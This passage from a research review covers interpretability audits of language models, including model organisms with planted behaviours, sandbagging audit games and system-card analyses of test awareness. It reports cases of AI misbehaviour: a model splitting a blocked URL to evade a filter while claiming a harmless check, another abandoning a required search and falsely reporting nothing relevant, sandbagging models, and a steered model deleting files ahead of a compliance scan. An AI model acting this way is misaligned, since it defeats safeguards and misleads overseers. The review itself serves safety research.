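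Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied this in 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each model and through its version from before the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

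*δ* = average of (*h*_fine-tuned − *h*_original)

The passages had no particular connection with the planted behaviour, but *δ* often revealed it. When the researchers converted *δ* into words for a model that had learned a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they used *δ* to steer a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave instructions for baking a cake.

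An AI agent with these readings identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it could ask them up to five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. The best agent without the readings managed 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. But the readings worked because of how researchers had planted the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to models with broad training for conversation, they found little or no trace of that training.

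Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. They tested this by removing the trace while the model processed text. At each token they replaced the part of the activation that lies along *δ* with the original model's value:

*h*_new = *P h*_original + (1 − *P*) *h*_fine-tuned, where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ / ‖*δ*‖²

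Here *P* picks out the part of a vector that points in the direction of *δ*, and everything else stays the same. The change made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted it.

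The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts reduced the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. However, the models also absorbed the planted facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined Qwen-14B versions of the AuditBench model organisms (models with planted behaviour). Their training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, often for no reason. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the model that flatters its users credited PRISM-4.

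AuditBench's developers replied that they ran their main experiments on Llama models and hardly used the Qwen ones. But another reply describes a tool that exploits this kind of leak by looking for completions that are much more likely under the target model than under a reference model. Its makers report that an auditor using it found the planted behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases. With the best tool in the original comparison, the figure was 58%. A model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training would have no such documents to leak.

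### The same behaviour from different training

Planted behaviour may be too easy to find, and mixing unrelated data into the training might fix this. Szablewski and colleagues tested this and several other ways of training. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. For each behaviour they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that the models showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because the behaviour was stronger there.

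The results still differed widely between training methods. One method came closer to normal development, because the researchers edited the data for a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a stage at the end. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour in only 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. The researchers also tried distillation, in which a clean model learns the behaviour by imitating the ordinary output of a model that already has it. This lowered the average to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the imitator doesn't pick up the traces left by the oddly written training data because it never sees that data.

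Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two and easier in two, and had little effect in four. This conflicts with the advice from Minder and colleagues, although they compared activations directly and mostly studied planted facts. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the ranking of training methods often changed with the behaviour, the tool or the underlying model. The order of the training data made little difference, so the variation is probably not just noise.

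Wang and colleagues found that more realistic models were harder to read in some cases and easier in others, so people can't simply discount the results from planted ones. When they re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their original abilities (a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge). Among their own medical models, those biased by race revealed more when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those biased by gender revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. The medical models also had almost no readable trace of the kind Minder and colleagues describe, although they had learned from narrow data.

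So narrow fine-tuning can make a tool look better or worse than it would on a normal model, and nobody can yet predict which. A tool's success rate on models trained one way is weak evidence of how well it will work on models trained another way, and even weaker evidence of how well it will work on behaviour that nobody planted.

Another problem is that the strongest results in both studies came from comparing a model that had a planted behaviour with the original model. For a natural behaviour, there may be no earlier version of the model that lacks it.

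### An out-of-place concept and an ordinary cause

The kind of clue investigators look for may matter as much as the training. Karvonen and colleagues describe a strategy that works on the "Taboo" models, which hide a secret word. The investigator lists the concepts that are active just as the model begins its reply, then looks for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. If "gold" is active and nobody has mentioned gold, it is probably the secret word.

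The same strategy would work on the recipe model with a favourite flour. An investigator would notice at once if a brand name were active while the model read a recipe that mentions no brands. But the strategy wouldn't explain why the model gave the quantity of tomatoes when the user asked about flour. There, the cause is already visible in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which part of the prompt it is.

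Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why tools that had helped with planted behaviour gave no uplift in CHIVE, their test on natural behaviour. Pando supports their explanation. Its behaviours are planted, but the cause of each decision is an ordinary detail of the input, and the logit lens and SAEs didn't help there either. This suggests that the type of cause matters at least as much as whether the behaviour was planted. Gradient attribution would be worth trying on CHIVE, which tested only tools that read activations.

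Out-of-place concepts can also accompany natural behaviour. For example, NLA descriptions of Claude mentioned a Russian-speaking user before it switched to Russian. A model that recognises a safety test without saying so might show a similar sign, because the prompt needn't contain the idea of a test. Success on planted secrets may therefore be some evidence that a method will work in cases like these, even if it is almost no evidence that the method will work on the flour and tomato examples.

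### What failure on a planted test shows

Planted tests still have the advantage of a complete answer key, which CHIVE lacks. Zhong and colleagues could find out why the SAE failed only because they knew which details each rule used.

Zhong and colleagues also argue that failure in a simple setting is informative. A real auditor has no list of ten details and no assurance that a short rule exists, so a tool that fails on Pando is unlikely to work in a real audit. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the planted case is easier in every way that matters. Pando's rules are arbitrary, so common sense doesn't help in guessing them, whereas many natural mistakes make sense once someone points out the cause. The damage that Wang and colleagues found may also have made some tools look worse. The SAEs came from the original Gemma and might not fit the fine-tuned models, though Zhong and colleagues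 partly checked this by mixing general text into the training of some models, and the SAE still didn't help. Pando's negative results should therefore lower confidence in these tools, but they don't prove that the tools would fail elsewhere.

Other researchers make planted models as hard a test as they can. *Three types of model organism* calls these worst-case models and includes AuditBench among them. The hope is that a technique that works on them will also work on real cases. But training a model not to confess makes it harder to question, not necessarily harder to interpret from its internals, and leaked training documents make it easier to catch. Success carries over only if the planted case is at least as hard as the natural one, and failure only if it is at least as easy. Many current tests are harder than natural cases in some ways and easier in others, so neither inference is safe.

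### What a planted test would need

To support claims about natural behaviour, a test on planted behaviour would first need a strong black-box baseline. The investigator without the tool should be able to ask for explanations, prefill replies and sample many prompts, using the same resources as the investigator with it. Some investigators should also get both the tool and the model's explanation. Pando's main comparison gave them only one. In a separate experiment, a more heavily tuned investigator that used both scored 79.5% on models with false explanations, barely more than the 78.7% for RelP alone. A tool that corrected false explanations would be especially valuable, because a real auditor doesn't know whether the model's explanation is true.

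The test would also need several models with each behaviour, trained by different methods, including distillation and, where possible, changes to the original training data. Szablewski and colleagues recommend matching how often each model shows the behaviour and giving no single model much weight. *Three types of model organism* similarly argues that a result is more likely to hold for a real system if it holds across all of several independent training methods.

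Each version should otherwise resemble a normal model, which researchers can check by measuring its knowledge, conversation and reasoning, and by looking for traces in its activations. Wang and colleagues suggest a cheap way to repair some of the damage, which is to average the weights of the planted model and the original:

*W*_merged = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q W*_planted

In one of their medical models, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the planted bias, and it moved the model's other abilities back towards normal. But they warn that developers could train models to do well on these checks without making the models more realistic.

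Most importantly, some of the planted behaviours should have ordinary causes, and investigators should have to explain them without access to the original model. Researchers could then run the same tools on natural behaviour and see whether the same ones perform best. The evidence so far can't settle this, because auditing games and CHIVE differ in both the questions posed and the kind of behaviour used. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could take a model that reads `randomNum` correctly, train it to be misled by the names `max` and `min`, and test each tool on both that model and Gemma, which makes the mistake naturally.

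## Can a method explain what a model does not know?

Gemma usually works through `randomNum` correctly and then gives the wrong range. It can do the task, so something must be interfering, and a tool that reads its activations might show what. Other mistakes happen because the model lacks the information. Suppose someone asks our recipe model when a certain village bakery opened, and it answers 1924 although the right answer is 1931. If the bakery never appeared in the training data, the model contains no correct year for something else to override. It gives a year because it was asked for one, and 1924 is a plausible year for a bakery to open.

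When a model uses a piece of knowledge, its computation should contain some evidence of this, such as the features for Texas that led Claude from Dallas to Austin. Ignorance doesn't have to leave any comparable evidence. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a reader suggests that many behaviours in CHIVE may just follow correlations in the training data, which would leave "little cognitive processing to pick up on". For example, Qwen may have picked the first show on the list because most lists of shows in its training data start with the best one. This is a conjecture, but it might help explain why the tools found so little.

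### What is left to explain about a guess

Even when a model's answer is a pure guess, there may be an explanation for why it gave that answer rather than another, and for why it didn't say "I don't know."

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it writes "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues consider this reasonable. Sentences like this in the training data usually end with the name of a sport, and a model with no information about Batkin can only pick a plausible one. An attribution graph could show features for sports raising the probability of "Pickleball", but if the choice among sports was close to random, there is no further reason why the model picked pickleball over another sport.

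A researcher can check whether a model's choice of sport needs explaining by running the prompt again. If 30 runs produce a dozen different sports, no particular sport needs explaining. If nearly all of them produce pickleball, there is a stable behaviour to investigate. Explaining it may still require the training data, because activations can show which associations a model has but not which documents created them.

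Explaining why a model doesn't know a fact may also require an account of its training data. The model could give the same answer because the bakery wasn't in the data or because it appeared once, with the wrong year. A tool that only reads activations has little chance of telling these explanations apart.

### Knowing and answering

Here, a model "knows" something if it can give or recognise the right answer under some conditions without the prompt supplying it. A model can therefore answer a question wrongly even though it knows the answer, and it can give a right answer it doesn't know if the prompt supplies it.

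| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows | Ordinary recall or reasoning | Error despite knowledge, including flattery (adopting a user's wrong opinion) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) |
| The model doesn't know | Lucky guess | Error of ignorance |

A benchmark's answer key shows whether an answer is right, but not whether the model knew it. Lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with four options, and that it either knows the answer or picks at random. It then knows 60% of the answers and correctly guesses a quarter of the remaining 40%, so one in seven of its right answers is a lucky guess. Anyone who used all its right answers as examples of knowledge would include those guesses.

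Asking the question again in different words and without the options removes most lucky guesses. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) takes a stricter approach and instructs its grader to count any specific guess as a hallucination (a fluent but unsupported statement), even if the guess is correct.

The table also leaves out models that decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, which suggests that they knew about the same amount. But Llama hallucinated in 30% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. So a model's rate of wrong answers depends on both what it knows and how willing it is to guess.

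### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have made more progress on explaining why models guess than on explaining what knowledge they lack. In an early study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They asked small Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

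They then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of the name:

separation score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For features that mark known names, the score is the known percentage minus the unknown one. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, to avoid features specific to one subject such as basketball. The top-ranked "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

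These features also influence whether the model answers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Preventing the model from writing in the feature's direction made it decline much less often. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and the feature seems to work partly by reducing that attention. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and strengthening the feature involved a large change, about twice the size of the activations themselves.

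Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the labels. A model might guess two facts about someone it doesn't know, or know a lot about someone but not the facts on the list. It may also recognise a name but have the facts wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small multilingual follow-up, found that the model confidently connected the Eiffel Tower with Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering the recognition features still worked. The features seem to track familiarity, which usually accompanies knowledge but can occur without it.

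### Why the model doesn't say so

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him, rather than guessing. The attribution graph suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default when Claude replies to a user, and that unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

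Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can also explain a natural hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. So Claude probably answered because it recognised his name, even though it didn't know the answer. Its choice of paper also makes sense, since Karpathy is known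 for work on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field.

This explanation of an error of ignorance is useful because it suggests that Claude will make similar mistakes on obscure questions about famous people, though it doesn't show why Claude lacked the title of a real Karpathy paper. However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism.

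A larger study followed in September 2026. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. Some of the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, and others because the text supplied with them left out something essential. Just before the model wrote its first word, the researchers computed

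Δ = (highest score of any token that would start an answer) − (highest score of any token that would start an admission such as "I don't know")

A positive Δ indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But Δ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

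Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining components barely helped, even when the researchers multiplied their output by 1,000. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did.

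They describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That is a good description of why a model answers when it shouldn't, but an average AUROC doesn't show that the warning signal was present in every failure. In some of them, the model may have had no sign that the question was unanswerable. A model might also recognise that nobody can know next year's election result, but have no way to recognise that it has never read about a bakery whose opening date is in the local archive.

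### Errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate wrong answers caused by ignorance from wrong answers given despite knowing the fact. They asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, trivia questions and collected six answers per question. If all six contained the right answer, they counted the fact as known. If none did, they attributed the error to ignorance. They excluded questions where one to five of the answers were right.

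They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. The mildest prompt told the model to be factual and precise. The harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. For example, Llama had answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but it answered the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

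Simhi and colleagues found that adding an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of the errors of ignorance. Other wordings worked just as well, so some of the corrections may have come from changing the prompt at all, since almost any edit might change a fragile wrong answer. The difference between the two kinds of error would still make sense, because a model presumably has to know the right answer to return to it.

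It is less clear whether the difference shows up inside the model. The researchers trained linear probes to sort answers into correct ones, errors despite knowledge and errors of ignorance. The probes were right 60% to 70% of the time after the harshest prompt and about 50% of the time after the others, compared with 33% for guessing. They therefore detect some trace of the difference, but not enough to diagnose individual errors with any confidence.

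Suppose a user writes, "I think Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox", and the model agrees. Karvonen and colleagues' test of planted hints suggests removing the user's opinion and asking again. If the model now answers "polar bear", it knew the answer and gave way to the user. If it names another wrong animal, the opinion influenced its answer, but there was no knowledge to override. The answer changes in both cases, so a test that only measures whether a hint mattered can't distinguish flattery from ignorance.

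### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Six wrong answers may not be enough to show that a model is ignorant. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold factual knowledge that they don't express. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from each of three small models. They measured knowledge by ranking instead of by a single answer:

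*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The scores can come from the model's outputs, for example from the probability it gives to each answer or to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. They can also come from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every output-based score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

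One example question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability Gemma gave them got three pairs right, because Gemma was most likely to say "BMW". Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct got five right, and the probe got all eight.

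Averaged over all the questions, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would have attributed all of these errors to ignorance.

The same data give a rough idea of how much the models guess. Their most likely answers were right 21% of the time. When the models answered each question 1,000 times, at least one answer was right for about 44% of questions, but the answer the probe ranked highest was right for only 24%. So for about 20% of questions, the models produced a right answer but the probe ranked a wrong one highest. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were guesses.

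In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in much stronger models without using their activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a direct question. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions about it without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, a direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

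GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Even when GPT-5.2 could reason, more than 70% of its errors were failures of recall. Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively.

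When the strongest models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they apparently hadn't stored. This suggests the test measures something real, though a hundred words of context may sometimes let a model work out a fact it hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

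They also suggest that hidden knowledge, which seems accessible only through activations, may be knowledge the model would state in the right context. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so better prompts might close part of the gap they found. That would be another case of the elicitation confounder from Pando. On either reading, the model's wrong answer wasn't due to ignorance, so the disagreement matters more for judging the probe's usefulness than for classifying the error.

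*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of evidence, finding that right answers are often among a model's most probable candidates even when it answers wrongly or says it is unsure. This is weaker evidence than a good ranking. If the question is which sport someone plays, a short list of likely sports will often contain the right one even if the model knows nothing about the person.

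### Why finding no trace doesn't prove ignorance

A researcher who samples a model's answers can miss something the model knows by stopping too early. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts, six attempts will all miss it 94% of the time. More attempts help, but Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that even 1,000 may not be enough. And a right answer that turns up only once in 1,000 attempts may be a lucky guess.

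A probe may fail because it reads the wrong layer or token, or because the information is in a form that a linear probe can't use. *LLMs Know More than They Show* found that information about whether an answer is true is concentrated in particular tokens, and that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset fail to generalise to others. A failed probe is therefore not enough to show that the model lacks the information, since a different probe, or the same one trained on different data, might find it.

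A more powerful probe doesn't always help, because it might learn the answers itself. Suppose researchers train a probe on thousands of labelled statements about who wrote which book. The probe could memorise that one author wrote several of the books and then recognise that author in a new statement, even if the target model has never connected the author with the book in that statement. The researchers would credit the model with knowledge that came from their own labels.

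Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They used a simple linear probe and made sure that its training questions didn't reveal the test answers. They trained it mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn how the model represents correct answers that it knows. They also had the probe rank many answers to the same question, because a probe that judges single answers might succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, even if the model doesn't know the right answer. Another control would be to run the same probe on a model that can't know the fact, as researchers did in the secret-keeping tests.

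Researchers can also misidentify the signal a probe finds. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucinations based on a false association in the training data from those with no such basis. They argue that the first kind looks like ordinary recall internally, because the model is retrieving a strong but misleading association. They conclude that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Answering "BMW" for the B58 bus could well be an error of the first kind. Such an error doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table, since the model has learned something relevant and is misled by it.

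It is easier to design a question that a model lacks the information to answer than to prove that it lacks the information for an existing question. Researchers can ask about an invented person or an event after the training data ends. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff and found the "unknown" features active more often, as expected, though they admit that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about a value missing from a supplied document, so the researchers know in advance that the model can't read the value there. The model may still guess correctly, but the researchers don't need a failed search to show that the information was missing.

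### Unable or unwilling

For safety, the most important version of the problem is telling whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it was sandbagging. Both produce wrong answers, and a capable model that is sandbagging has good reason to make its mistakes look like real failures.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could tell the difference. One team trained five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three harmless ones with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers. At first, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. When it could also train the models, it classified two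 of the five correctly.

The probes did better than reading transcripts on one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms. Five models are too few to estimate how reliable any of these methods is, and the researchers had trained the behaviour into the sandbaggers directly. Still, the result gives little reason to think investigators could make this judgement about a real model.

Training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. One example can hardly teach a model chemistry or programming, so a large improvement is good evidence that the model already had the ability. It doesn't show that the earlier errors were deliberate, though, because some of the harmless models improved too. They presumably also had abilities that they weren't showing, but no policy of hiding them.

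An interpretability tool that found the right answer in the activations would also leave open whether the model had failed to recall the answer or had withheld it. The investigator would need separate evidence to tell which. If neither training nor the tool finds any ability, the model may be unable to do the task. But Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be harder to elicit from models that sandbag for their own reasons than from the ones they trained.

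### Which benchmark errors make fair test items

A wrong answer on a benchmark is a fair test of an interpretability method if there is something for the method to find. The best candidates are errors that the model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, that recur from run to run, and that disappear after a small change to the prompt. The `randomNum` mistake meets all three conditions. Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal would too, if it recurred. For these errors, the researcher has evidence that the model could do better and has measured a prompt change that corrects the error. The method's explanation can then be tested on whether it predicts the effect of that change.

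Such a test has to be built separately for each model. Simhi and colleagues found that only about 10% to 36% of errors despite knowledge overlapped between any two of their three models, counting only questions both could answer. Another model would therefore answer many questions on a fixed list of one model's errors correctly, or get them wrong for a different reason. ErrorMap's categories don't solve this, because they don't show whether the model knew the answer.

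Failures of recall are also promising test cases, particularly for strong models, if Calderon and colleagues are right that these failures now account for most factual errors. Suppose a model can correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. If the direction of the question causes the failure, the model should also fail on other reversed facts and succeed when those questions are turned round. Both predictions are easy to check. The deeper cause may be the order in which the training documents mention the two names, which can't be determined from activations alone. Researchers should therefore specify before the test which of these explanations they will accept.

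Errors of ignorance make poor test items if the question is why the model got the fact wrong. "It didn't know" may be the whole answer, and a method shouldn't lose points for failing to find a mechanism that doesn't exist. These errors can be fair items if the question is why the model didn't decline. Claude guessed when asked for a paper by Karpathy but declined when the name was changed to Batson, and a good explanation should predict that change. A test can also fairly ask why the model chose a particular guess, but only if the model makes that guess repeatedly.

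The scored questions should exclude wrong answers that change on every run, questions with a faulty answer key, and right answers that may be lucky guesses. Some cases of ignorance that researchers have created on purpose would still be worth including as controls. For example, when a model invents a birthplace for a basketball player who doesn't exist, a trustworthy method should report that it found no specific knowledge behind the answer. If the method instead explains in detail how the model confused two players, investigators should have less trust in its explanations of other mistakes.

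## How are explanations used in safety assessments that have no answer key?

AI companies often publish a system card when they release a model, a long report on the model's abilities and behaviour in tests. Anthropic has used interpretability tools in its cards since September 2025, mostly to investigate what a model may have recognised or intended without saying so. There is no ground truth for such states. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples in the cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

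Some of the evidence comes from tools that describe the activations behind something the model did. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers suppress a representation and test whether the behaviour changes.

### Reading the activations behind a single action

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes how the company searched for concealed misbehaviour. Probes for concepts such as dishonesty scored every transcript during most of the model's later training. A Claude-based investigator then studied the most worrying transcripts, mainly with an NLA, and looked for places where the activations seemed inconsistent with the model's written reasoning.

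In one test, Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command contained the same address split into pieces, starting with "ht" and "tps://". The NLA's descriptions of these pieces included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter", and Anthropic concluded that the model represented its action as getting around the restriction. This is probably right, but a careful reader of the transcript would have suspected the same, because there are few other reasons to split up an address that a filter has just rejected.

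Another reading was less predictable. Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it stopped after one search and declared that nothing relevant existed. The NLA's descriptions of its final message mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although a counter showed that the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because it mistakenly associated its situation with running out of tokens. An ordinary experiment could test this causal claim by removing the counter, or telling the model it can't run out, and seeing whether it searches for longer. Anthropic describes no such experiment for this case.

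Mythos 5 also described in detail an image that wasn't there, while the NLA repeatedly described the content as fabricated. Anthropic had reported a similar case for Claude Opus 4.8 a few weeks earlier, using an SAE. A feature labelled "missing attachment" was active during the model's reasoning, though the reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing. Similar results from two different tools on two models make it more likely that the models registered the missing image, but they don't explain why the models made up a description anyway.

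The hardest case to interpret is one in which Mythos 5 behaved well. Someone had written the start of a harmful reply for it to continue, and it continued briefly, then refused. Nothing in its text mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions repeatedly did. Anthropic says it can't determine whether the suspicion of being tested contributed to the refusal, which is what a safety assessor most needs to know.

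Anthropic also warns that NLAs can hallucinate. One way to check for false alarms is to use the tool where no test is taking place. In automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns. In real coding sessions, the tool found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. So the tool doesn't flag test awareness indiscriminately, but the real sessions were also more ordinary than the audits, and it might still raise false alarms about situations that are strange but real.

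For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three ways of measuring this awareness. It used probes, counted how many of 300 sampled tokens had an NLA description that mentioned a test, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real sessions and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other. On audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as on actual sessions, while the other two measures gave markedly higher ones. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether the measures capture different aspects of awareness or some of them are just noisy.

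### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in Anthropic's safety tests, but it often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) examines how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the tests.

They first used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, the features that had become more active included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". A method that doesn't read activations pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between two models by changing the scores they give to each possible next token:

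amplified score = new model's score + *α* × (new model's score − old model's score)

With *α* = 0, the amplified model is the ordinary new model. As the researchers raised *α*, statements that the scenarios were tests appeared more often in its replies, and often earlier.

They then suppressed ten SAE features and four directions that they had obtained from pairs of prompts. For example, one pair consisted of a sentence saying that the assistant is being tested and one saying that it is talking to a user. The direction is the difference between the activations for the two sentences, and suppressing it means subtracting some of it at every token:

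*v* = *h*_test − *h*_conversation

*h*_new = *h* − *c v*

If *c* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The experiment used three sets of scenarios. In the "honeypots", the model gets an apparently unobserved chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression |
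|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the last column are the highest for any feature or direction. On the honeypots, most produced misaligned actions 1% to 5% of the time, or never. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but is also better behaved than its predecessor for other reasons.

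In one honeypot, the model has been sharing its company's techniques with students and learns that a compliance scan is about to find the files. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the testing direction, it deleted them, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for a misbehaving model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning.

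This is much stronger evidence than a reading, but it doesn't show how awareness affects behaviour. A model might be performing for the tester, or the idea of a test might remind it of its principles. The effect may also be small in normal use. The researchers took 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version, with nothing suppressed. Among those that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The 8–9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside tests, because both the scenarios and the altered model are artificial.

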